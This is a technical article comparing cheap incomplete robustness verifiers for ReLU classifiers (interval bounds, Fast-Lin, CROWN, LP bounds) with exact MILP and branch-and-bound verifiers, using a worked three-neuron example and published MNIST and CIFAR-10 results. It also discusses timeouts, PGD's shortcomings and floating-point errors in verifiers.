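# How Loose Are Cheap Robustness Certificates? Measuring Incomplete Verifiers Against Exact Answers

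## Robust accuracy, cheap certificates and exact answers

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that aims to prove statements about a trained network's outputs. Most of the work concerns classifiers, and the statement to be proved is usually that the network is robust, meaning that it still labels an input correctly after any sufficiently small change to it. Classifiers often lack this property. A network can label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. A robustness certificate is a proof that none exists within a stated distance of a given input.

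The programs that look for such proofs are called verifiers, and they differ greatly in how much computation they need. A fast, incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation that is easy to bound. Its proofs are valid, but it finds none for many inputs where the network is robust. An exact verifier settles every input if it has enough time, but it takes too long on large networks. On small networks, we can run both on the same test images and count how many robust images the incomplete verifier fails to certify. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show why it misses them.

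Proof matters because an input can pass testing without being robust. The standard test is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts near the input and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most damages the classification, moving back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, one may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 on which 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts failed to change the label. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a 2.

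### The margin problem

The networks in this literature are mostly ReLU classifiers, which alternate affine layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). An affine layer takes a vector x to Wx + b, where the weight matrix W and bias vector b are learned in training. A ReLU then takes each resulting number z to max(0, z). A last affine layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that convolutions and the shortcut connections of residual networks are affine too, so this description also covers networks that use them. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the whole network becomes one affine function, so verification is difficult only because those signs are not known.

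Below, a small change means a change of at most ε to each coordinate of the input. The number ε is called the radius, and the set of inputs within that radius is called the l-infinity ball, which is a box with sides of length 2ε. For images, verifiers usually also require each pixel to stay within its valid range.

The margin against a rival class is the true class's score minus the rival's. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, define verification as finding the smallest margin over this ball and over all rivals. If that minimum is positive, the input is robust. Every verifier below computes either the minimum or a guaranteed lower bound on it.

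The running example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the point to certify is the origin, so both inputs range from −ε to ε. There are three hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁),

and a single rival class, against which the margin is

m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

At the origin the margin is 1.5. We can find its true minimum over the square by considering three cases. Where x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both h₁ and h₂ are active and sum to 2x₁, while h₃ equals x₁, so m = 1.5 − x₁. Where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, all three neurons output zero and m = 1.5. In the rest of the square, exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is active, with the value x₁ + |x₂|, and h₃ is at least x₁, so m ≥ 1.5 − |x₂|. The margin is therefore never below 1.5 − ε, and it equals 1.5 − ε at the point (ε, 0). This means the network is robust at the origin for every radius below 1.5. The value 1.5 is the input's minimum adversarial distortion,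 the smallest radius at which some change can upset the classification.

### What a verifier can promise

Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties of verification methods in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the optimisation side of the field. A sound method certifies an input only if the input is robust. A complete method always returns an answer and reports a failure of robustness only where there is one. All the verifiers here are sound. Those that need little computation are incomplete. When their lower bound on the margin is negative, the true margin may be negative or the bound may just be loose, and the calculation does not show which. The exact verifiers are complete, so given enough time they return either a proof or a counterexample for every input.

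Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their ball, and exact robust error is 100% minus that share. Certified accuracy is the share that a particular verifier proves robust, and certified error is 100% minus that share. Because the verifier is sound, certified accuracy never exceeds exact robust accuracy. The gap is the difference between them in percentage points. If 900 of 1,000 test images are robust at some radius and an incomplete verifier proves 700 of them robust, the gap at that radius is 20 points. PGD gives a lower bound on exact robust error. Each successful attack proves that an input is not robust, so the bound is the share of test images that the network already misclassifies or that PGD attacks successfully.

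Complexity results give strong reasons to expect some gap. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the network's size. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of roughly ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. The theorem applies to perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, not by the largest change. It also concerns the worst case, so a fast verifier may still do very well on the networks that people actually train, and how well it does has to be measured.

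Experimenters stop an exact verifier after a fixed time per input, and Tjeng and colleagues note that it then behaves like an incomplete one, with some inputs left unresolved. In that case the experiment gives a range that must contain the exact robust error. A longer time limit can narrow this range, whereas running a purely incomplete method for longer offers no comparable improvement.

### Interval bounds

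The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper limit, and pushes them through the network layer by layer. For an affine layer, Gowal and colleagues work with the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each interval:

new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The new limits are the midpoint minus and plus the half-width. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it simply takes the limits l and u to ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

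In the example, the inputs to the three ReLUs have midpoint 0 and half-widths 2ε, 2ε and ε. So far nothing is lost. The coordinates of the input vary independently, which makes intervals exact for the first affine layer of any network, as Tjeng and colleagues observe. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2ε, and h₃ lies between 0 and ε. The margin subtracts h₁ and h₂ and adds h₃, so the lower limit takes h₁ and h₂ at their largest and h₃ at its smallest:

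m ≥ 1.5 − 2ε − 2ε + 0 = 1.5 − 4ε.

This is positive for radii below 0.375, a quarter of the true figure.

The calculation treated the margin as one quantity. Bounding the two class scores separately and then subtracting would give a looser bound. Suppose the true class's score were 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₃ and the rival's were h₂ + h₃, so that their difference is the same margin as before. The true score is at least 1.5 − 2ε and the rival's is at most 3ε, which gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 5ε on the margin. This bound is looser because it sets h₃ to 0 in one score and to ε in the other. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction before they compute any bound, and Weng and colleagues do the same for their linear bounds.

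### Linear-relaxation bounds

An interval shows how large a neuron's value can get, but not which inputs make it large. Linear-relaxation methods keep this information by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions instead of constants, so the dependence on the inputs carries over to the next layer.

Let l and u be the limits on a ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always active and outputs z. If u ≤ 0 it is always inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear already and call for no approximation. The ReLU is unstable if l < 0 < u, and then Fast-Lin, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues, encloses it between two parallel lines:

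u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), the endpoints of the ReLU's graph on this interval. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

The method then bounds the margin by working backwards through the network. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the method replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The resulting bound is linear in that layer's ReLU inputs, and therefore in the previous layer's outputs, so the same substitution can be repeated back to the input layer. This leaves one linear function of x, whose minimum over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

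All three ReLUs in the example are unstable, with l = −u, so each slope is 1/2. The substitutions are

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, h₃ ≥ x₁/2.

Put into the margin, they give

m ≥ 1.5 − 2ε − x₁ + x₁/2 = 1.5 − 2ε − x₁/2.

The input x₂ has dropped out. The worst case is x₁ = ε, which gives 1.5 − 2.5ε and certifies radii below 0.6.

In the deeper layers of a larger network, the limits l and u that determine a neuron's lines are unknown. Weng and colleagues compute them by running the same procedure on every neuron in turn, starting from the first layer, so any looseness in early limits affects the slopes of later lines. The limits also depend on ε, usually not in a simple way, so the largest radius the method can certify has to be found by binary search. In the example, the radius can be read off the formula because all biases inside the ReLUs are zero and everything scales with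 ε. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reached the same layer-by-layer procedure by starting instead from the dual of a linear program.

The lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ and picks the lower one separately for each neuron. Fast-Lin is the special case of equal slopes. Any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and using such a line for h₃ changes the example's bound to 1.5 − (3 − a)ε. A slope of 1 gives 1.5 − 2ε, which is better than Fast-Lin's bound, and a slope of 0 gives 1.5 − 3ε, which is worse. As Huchette and colleagues describe it, CROWN uses whichever of these two slopes leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. This rule does not settle the choice for h₃, because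 its limits are −ε and ε and both slopes leave the same area on a symmetric interval. Slope 1 is better because of the role x₁ plays in the other two neurons, which a rule that examines one neuron at a time does not take into account.

### The LP bound

Why settle for a single lower line? The ReLU lies above both 0 and z, and the best convex lower bound uses the two together. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed to do so. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, he keeps three inequalities:

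h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on that interval, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. If we relax every unstable ReLU to its triangle and leave the affine layers unchanged, minimising the margin becomes a linear program (LP), which can be solved efficiently. Its optimum is the LP bound. Every true behaviour of the network satisfies the constraints, so the LP bound cannot exceed the true minimum and is therefore sound.

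Backward substitution cannot handle the triangle relaxation, because two lower lines per neuron would produce exponentially many combinations over the layers. Huchette and colleagues give this as the reason propagation methods use only one lower line per neuron.

The example's linear program is small enough to solve by hand. The margin falls as h₁ and h₂ rise, so both go to their upper edges, which are the same lines as in Fast-Lin. It rises with h₃, so h₃ goes to the bottom of its triangle, max(0, x₁). That leaves

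m ≥ 1.5 − 2ε − x₁ + max(0, x₁),

and the last two terms together are never negative. The LP bound is 1.5 − 2ε, and the certified radius is 0.75.

The sloping upper edge makes the linear program's bound tighter than the interval bound here. Reluplex, a complete verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, uses a coarser relaxation, with h ≤ u in place of the slope. Under that constraint, h₁ and h₂ in the example can both equal 2ε at any input, so the linear program gives 1.5 − 4ε, the same as the interval result.

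Like the lines, the triangle requires limits l and u for every neuron. Ehlers first takes them from interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs that minimise and maximise each neuron in turn, and can repeat the process with the tighter triangles that result. With two linear programs per neuron, a network with millions of neurons requires solving millions of them for one image. In the 2018 tests by Weng and colleagues, on a single processor core and a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took about 1.1 seconds per image and a linear-programming baseline about 53 seconds. A more thorough version of the LP method was impractical at that size. The extra computation is harder to justify because relaxations of the same kind cannot improve on the LP bound. Salman and colleagues prove that it is the best that any method that relaxes each ReLU separately can achieve.

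### Which lost correlation costs what

The four answers for the example stand side by side as follows.

| Method | Smallest margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.5 − 4ε | 0.375 |
| Fast-Lin | 1.5 − 2.5ε | 0.6 |
| LP bound | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.75 |
| Exact | 1.5 − ε | 1.5 |

At ε = 0.5, the LP bound and Fast-Lin both certify the input, but interval bounds do not. At 0.7, only the LP bound certifies it. At 1, all three methods fail, although the true margin never drops below 0.5. Whether the input counts towards a method's gap therefore depends on both the method and the radius.

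The interval bound is loose partly because it lets h₁ and h₂ reach 2ε together. h₁ reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε) of the square and h₂ only at (ε, −ε), so x₂ would have to be at both ends of its range at once. Fast-Lin keeps x₂ as a variable, and it cancels because it has opposite signs in the two neurons. This cancellation alone would tighten the bound by ε, to 1.5 − 3ε, even if h₃ still entered as the constant 0.

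The next loss comes from ignoring the link between h₃ and the other two neurons. Interval bounds set h₃ to 0, its value when x₁ ≤ 0, but give h₁ and h₂ values that require x₁ = ε. At x₁ = ε, h₃ is actually ε, which offsets part of what h₁ and h₂ subtract. Fast-Lin's lower line sets h₃ to ε/2 there, which recovers half of the loss. The triangle's constraint h₃ ≥ x₁ recovers the other half.

The LP bound is then still too low by ε. The linear program uses one consistent pair (x₁, x₂) throughout, but it treats the on–off states of h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. The upper edge of a triangle overestimates the ReLU everywhere except at the two ends of its interval. The overestimate is ε − |x₁ + x₂|/2 for h₁ and ε − |x₁ − x₂|/2 for h₂. These add up to 2ε minus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, and since neither |x₁| nor |x₂| can exceed ε, the sum is never less than ε. No single input therefore makes both edges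 exact, but the relaxation contains no constraint that captures this.

Adding the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + ε makes the linear program return the exact answer, 1.5 − ε. This inequality holds everywhere on the square, whereas the two triangles together allow h₁ + h₂ to reach x₁ + 2ε. Because it involves both neurons, analysing each neuron separately cannot produce it. Huchette and colleagues point out in their survey that the triangle is not even the tightest convex region for one neuron when its inputs are considered separately as well as through their weighted sum. For h₁ the tightest upper limit is ε plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This refinement doesn't improve the bound in the example, which stays at 1.5 − 2ε because h₁ = h₂ = ε is still allowed at the origin. Researchers have built relaxations that treat several neurons jointly, but according to the survey the analysis quickly becomes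 intractable as neurons are added.

### The exact encoding

Complete verifiers recover what the triangles lose by restoring the on–off states. One way to do so is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and describe the neuron by four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

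If a = 0, the third inequality gives h ≤ 0 and the first gives h ≥ 0, so h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the fourth gives h ≤ z and the second gives h ≥ z, so h = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining upper limit adds no restriction. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two linear pieces of the ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU is already linear, so it needs no such variable. The network becomes a MILP with one 0/1 variable per unstable ReLU, and its optimum is the true smallest margin.

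The encoding also yields the triangle if a can take any value between 0 and 1. The third inequality then requires a to be at least h/u, and the fourth requires a to be at most 1 − (h − z)/|l|. Such an a exists when the lower limit is at most the upper one, which rearranges to h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the sloping edge of the triangle. The LP bound therefore comes from solving the exact problem with neurons allowed to be partly on. In the example, one optimum of the linear program is at the origin, with h₁ = h₂ = ε and both a variables equal to one half, but both neurons in the real network output 0 there.

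The quality of l and u also affects the exact method. Any valid limits make the encoding correct, but with tighter limits, more ReLUs are provably stable and need no 0/1 variable. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with intervals and use linear programs only for neurons that intervals leave unstable. When they skipped the intervals and went straight to linear programs on one test network, the average time to compute limits rose from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image.

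### Branch-and-bound

MILP solvers and dedicated neural network verifiers both use branch-and-bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it in a form that covers both. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It takes a subproblem, splits it in two, and computes a quick lower bound on the margin in each part. A part with a positive bound cannot contain a counterexample, so the algorithm drops it. If the algorithm finds a point with a negative margin, that point is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise it keeps splitting until the list is empty, which proves robustness. The usual split picks one unstable ReLU and considers z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately. Within each part that ReLU is linear and no longer needs the triangle relaxation. Once every ReLU has a fixed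 sign, a linear program decides the subproblem exactly, as Ehlers shows, so the procedure is complete. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Ehlers's own tool, Planet, are both instances of it.

Applied to the example, two splits suffice to recover the exact answer. Fix the signs of the inputs to h₁ and h₂, and keep only the triangle's constraints for h₃:

- If both are active, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. With h₃ ≥ x₁ the margin is at least 1.5 − x₁.
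- If only h₁ is active, its value is x₁ + x₂, and h₃ ≥ x₁ leaves at least 1.5 − x₂.
- If only h₂ is active, the same step leaves at least 1.5 + x₂.
- If neither is active, the margin is at least 1.5.

The lowest value any of these can take is 1.5 − ε, which is the true minimum. The third neuron did not have to be split because the constraint h₃ ≥ x₁ was already tight wherever it affected the minimum.

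A run at a given radius needs only some of the cases. At ε = 0.8, for example, the true smallest margin is 0.7 and the LP bound is −0.1. Splitting on h₁ gives a bound of 0.3 in the inactive half, so the algorithm drops that half. The bound in the active half is still −0.1, so the overall bound has not improved. Splitting the active half on h₂ gives a bound of 0.7 in both parts, which completes the proof.

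It works better to split first on h₃, which here means splitting on the sign of x₁, and to recompute the limits of the other neurons in each half. With x₁ ≥ 0, the inputs to h₁ and h₂ range from −ε to 2ε instead of from −2ε to 2ε, the triangles shrink, and the bound becomes 1.5 − (5/3)ε, or about 0.17. With x₁ ≤ 0, it is 1.5 − (4/3)ε, or about 0.43. Both bounds are positive, so one split is enough. Without the recomputed limits, the bound would have stayed at 1.5 − 2ε in each half. Bunel and colleagues use this effect in a variant that recomputes all limits after each split. They report that the new limits tighten the relaxation but take a lot of computation, and that on some problems it is better to update only some of the layers.

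How to choose the next ReLU to split is a research topic of its own. Bunel and colleagues use a fast, rough bound to estimate how much each candidate split would help, then choose the most promising one. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains the choice by reinforcement learning, gives a toy network in which splitting on one neuron immediately closes one of the two branches, while splitting on its neighbour closes neither. For networks with few inputs, cutting the input box into smaller boxes can work better than splitting ReLUs. Most modern verifiers combine case splitting with fast bound propagation, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) lists two of the best-known tools, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, as built on branch-and-bound. As of August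 2026, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes branch-and-bound as the state of the art for robustness around a single input.

The exact methods therefore also use the fast bounds, and they run more slowly when those bounds are loose. A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, and only good bounds keep the search from visiting most of them. Tjeng and colleagues verified a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST handwritten digits at radius 0.1. On average, they could not prove about 546 ReLUs stable per image, and verification took 136 seconds. A network with the same architecture, trained to be easy to certify, had about 121 such ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds.

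## How the gap is measured

The simplest measure of an incomplete verifier's shortfall is the gap, in percentage points, between exact robust accuracy and certified accuracy. Dividing this gap by exact robust accuracy gives the share of robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify. In the earlier example of a 20-point gap, that share is 200 out of 900 robust images, or 22%.

The gap in percentage points and the share of robust inputs a verifier misses differ more when few inputs are robust. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact results with certificates from Wong and Kolter's linear bounds. On a small convolutional network for MNIST at radius 0.1, exact robust accuracy was 95.62% and the linear bounds certified 94.18%, a gap of 1.44 points. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at radius 8/255, exact robust accuracy was between 22.40%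 and 22.71% and the linear bounds certified 21.48%, a gap of at most 1.23 points. The gap in points was slightly smaller on CIFAR-10, but the linear bounds missed between 4.1% and 5.4% of the robust images there, compared with 1.5% on MNIST.

### Radii and margins

The ratio of the certified radius to the minimum adversarial distortion is one measure of how close a verifier came to certifying the inputs it missed, which a count of certificates at one radius does not show. In the running example, the ratio is 0.25 for interval bounds, 0.4 for Fast-Lin and 0.5 for the LP bound.

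Measuring the ratio on real networks requires the exact distortion for each input, which a complete verifier can find by minimising the size of the change directly or by binary search over radii. Tjeng and colleagues did this for 100 MNIST images on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained without robustness in mind. On average, the best radius certified by an incomplete verifier was less than half the true distortion. This compares two averages, so images with large distortions affect the result more than they would in an average of the individual ratios.

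An input contributes to the accuracy gap only at radii between its certified radius and its minimum adversarial distortion. With the LP bound, the example input contributes at radii between 0.75 and 1.5. A verifier whose certified radii are all half the true ones can therefore show a gap of zero if the experimenter picks a radius outside this range for every test input.

The error in the margin bound is the true smallest margin minus the verifier's lower bound on it. This error causes the whole gap, because exact bounds would be positive for every robust input. But the error prevents a robust input from being certified only if it is at least as large as the true margin. At ε = 0.5, the true smallest margin is 1 and the LP bound is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the verifier still certifies the input. At ε = 1, the true margin is 0.5 and the LP bound is −0.5, so the error is 1 and the verifier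 fails to certify the input, even though it is robust.

| Measure | Interval bounds | Fast-Lin | LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified radius ÷ minimum adversarial distortion | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Margin error at ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Certified at ε = 0.5? | no | yes | yes |
| Margin error at ε = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Certified at ε = 1? | no | no | no |

By the count of certificates, Fast-Lin and the LP bound do equally well at ε = 0.5, and all three methods do equally badly at ε = 1. Their margin errors differ at both radii. However, multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten makes every margin error ten times larger without changing any classification, certificate or certified radius. Margin errors are therefore useful for comparing verifiers on one network, but comparing them across networks is risky unless the experimenter first normalizes them, for example by dividing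 by the margin at the unperturbed input.

### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, propose a measure for interval bounds that avoids this problem of scale. For each network output, the propagation tightness, τ, is the width of the smallest interval that contains every value the output reaches over the ball, divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means that they are extremely loose.

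In the running example, the true margin ranges from 1.5 − ε to 1.5, a width of ε. Interval bounds give 1.5 − 4ε to 1.5 + ε, a width of 5ε, so τ is 0.2 at every radius. This is lower than the radius ratio of 0.25 because τ includes the slack at the upper end of the interval, which does not affect certification.

τ also leaves out how large the margin was to begin with. Suppose the constant in the example's margin were 0.5 instead of 1.5. All the widths would stay the same, and so would τ. At ε = 0.3, interval bounds certify the original network with a bound of 0.3. For the altered network they give −0.7, although its true smallest margin is 0.2 and the input is still robust. Two networks with equal τ can therefore have very different accuracy gaps. And since τ describes only interval bounds, a low value does not imply that a tighter verifier would also fail.

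The easiest case to calculate is a deep linear network, which is a stack of weight matrices W₁ to W_L with no ReLUs between them. Such a network amounts to a single matrix, the product of all the others, and this gives the exact width. Interval bounds take absolute values at each layer before multiplying. For a ball with the same radius in every coordinate,

τ = (row sums of |W_L ⋯ W₁|) ÷ (row sums of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|),

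with one value for each output. Take a first layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and a second layer that adds them. The product of the two matrices is (2, 0), because x₂ cancels, and its row sum is 2. The product of the absolute values is (2, 2), with row sum 4, so τ is 1/2. Mao and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network has exact interval bounds for every input box only if no such cancellation ever occurs. For each pair of an input and an output, the paths between them must all have the same sign, ignoring those with weight zero.

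In a ReLU network, finding the true range of the outputs is as hard as exact verification. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local version of τ at a given input. If no ReLU's input is exactly zero, very small changes to the network's input don't switch any ReLU on or off. The network is then linear around that point, so they delete the inactive neurons and apply the formula above. The result is the ratio of the true box's growth rate to the interval-bound box's growth rate as the radius increases from zero.

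The local value depends on the input. In the running example, it is undefined at the origin, where all three ReLU inputs are zero. At (0.5, 0.2), all three neurons are active and the margin is 1.5 − x₁, so τ is 1/5. At (0.2, 0.5), h₂ is inactive, the margin is 1.5 − x₂, and τ is 1/3.

Mao and colleagues tested the local value at radii used in practice by comparing it with the true τ, computed with a MILP, on a small three-layer convolutional network for MNIST. They trained the network at radius 0.05, once with PGD and once with interval bounds. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. They attribute the close agreement to the small number of unstable ReLUs, about 1% in networks and at radii typical of this literature. But the share was about 11% in the adversarially trained network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at radius 0.1. The comparison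 also used a small network, whereas most of the experiments by Mao and colleagues use one with seven layers. The local value takes little enough compute to track across many networks, and by doing so they found that τ falls with depth before training and rises under interval-bound training.

### When the exact verifier runs out of time

Every measure so far except local τ depends on exact answers. When the verifier times out on some images, the exact robust error can only be narrowed to a range, called an exact bracket. The lower end counts the images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier found a counterexample. The upper end also counts the unresolved images, as if none of them were robust.

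The width of the range on exact robust error varies greatly between networks. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues narrowed the exact robust error of one large MNIST network to between 2.73% and 2.74%. Their widest range, from 14.36% to 30.81%, was for a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Its developers had trained it for certification with bounds from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation than linear programming. Those bounds certify 65.23% of the test images, while the exact robust accuracy is between 69.19% and 85.64%, so the gap could be from about 4 to 20 percentage points.

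Certificates from the incomplete verifier are also proofs, so they can narrow such a bracket. For this network, the semidefinite bounds certified 372 of the images on which the MILP solver timed out. Adding these certificates lowers the upper end of the bracket to 27.09% of the 10,000 test images, so the gap must be at least 7.7 points.

Computing the gap without the unresolved images would probably make the incomplete verifier look better than it is, because images that were hard for the exact verifier were also hard for the incomplete one. The solver timed out on 1,645 images, and the semidefinite bounds certified about 23% of those, compared with 65% of the whole test set.

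How precisely the gap can be measured also depends on the solver. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi resolved every image and gave an exact robust error of 4.38%. Two open-source solvers narrowed it only to a range, 4.30% to 4.82% for Cbc and 3.50% to 7.30% for GLPK. The linear bounds gave a certified error of 5.82% on this network, which falls inside GLPK's range, so the GLPK results alone could not show whether those bounds had failed to certify any robust images.

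Researchers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and 25% of second-layer weights to zero in the 500-neuron network, the bracket on robust error narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%, while ordinary test error rose by only 0.04 percentage points. The new bracket applies to the altered network and does not determine the original network's exact robust error.

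### Why PGD is a poor substitute

PGD is much faster than a complete verifier, but it can only give an upper limit on the gap. Subtracting certified accuracy from the share of images that survive the attack gives this limit, which counts both robust images that the incomplete verifier failed to certify and non-robust images for which PGD found no adversarial example.

The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues let us separate looseness from failed attacks. They tested MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for certification at its own radius. At radius 0.1, PGD accuracy exceeded certified accuracy by 1.71 points, of which 0.27 came from failed attacks. At radius 0.4, the difference was 23.27 points, of which 9.76 came from failed attacks. Treating the whole difference as looseness would overstate the gap by about a fifth at the smaller radius and by nearly three quarters at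 the larger one.

Tjeng and colleagues sorted vulnerable MNIST images by their minimum adversarial distortion and ran PGD on each from one random starting point. The attack nearly always worked when the distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached the radius. PGD succeeds only if its steps lead from the starting point to an adversarial example, and few starting points are likely to lead to one when the nearest is almost at the edge of the ball. More restarts help, but an experimenter without exact answers can't tell how many are enough.

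Networks can have counterexamples that strong attacks routinely miss. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 such counterexamples in 26 networks. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation within the radius and trained the network to misclassify the perturbed input by a narrow margin, while using adversarial training to remove other counterexamples. They kept the margin narrow because a larger one made the planted counterexample easier for attacks to find, and they discarded every case where a stronger attack found a counterexample. Because these networks are artificial, they do not show how often ordinary training produces counterexamples that attacks miss.

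### Bugs and floating-point errors

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to test verifiers, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three leading verifiers. They also describe a 2023 verification competition in which Marabou returned a proof for every instance of one benchmark. The organisers later found the results unsound because of problems with an external solver. False proofs from the complete verifier inflate the exact robust accuracy used to measure the gap, so the incomplete verifier looks looser than it is.

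Correctly programmed verifiers can give wrong answers too. Their proofs usually concern a network that computes with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to attack MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, and found the point in its ball with the smallest margin. They then tried random changes to that point of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, looking for one that made rounding errors change the label. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each tested with five implementations of the same convolution.

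Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the darkened versions. Its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the limit of robustness, which kept it from certifying any of them wrongly. A gap measurement would count all the darkened images as robust images that CROWN missed, although the network as it actually runs can be made to change its answer on some of them.

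This probably has little effect on published gaps. The attack requires an image whose smallest margin is almost exactly zero, and Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness of each image very finely to get one. Their 82 successes are not an error rate for ordinary test images, and timeouts are usually a much larger source of uncertainty. The problem is more serious when someone relies on a certificate for security, because an attacker can search for such images. An attacker who can also choose the network can fool CROWN. Jia and Rinard built a network in which rounding activates a neuron that is never active in real arithmetic, which changes the classification.

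Jia and Rinard argue that verifying at radius 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 does not solve the problem, because there is no guaranteed limit on how much error rounding can cause in a verifier that ignores it. They suggest using solvers that round every bound in the safe direction, or networks with weights and activations coarse enough to remove rounding errors.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't guarantee correct certificates either. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined an incomplete verifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The verifier still certified some inputs wrongly because the network itself ran in floating-point. The radii involved were too small to matter in practice with standard 32-bit numbers, but some were large enough to matter with 16-bit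 formats.

Murray then added a safe allowance for rounding to the certificate and measured the effect on 32-bit networks. The share of test images certified fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, from 83.65% to 82.16% on Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images), and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. These radii limit the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between inputs, so the percentages are not comparable with those for l-infinity balls. But they show that a worst-case allowance for rounding can itself introduce a large shortfall. A fair measurement of the gap should therefore use the same arithmetic for the incomplete verifier and the exact one.

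Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including every rounding step. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 verification problems of this kind. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

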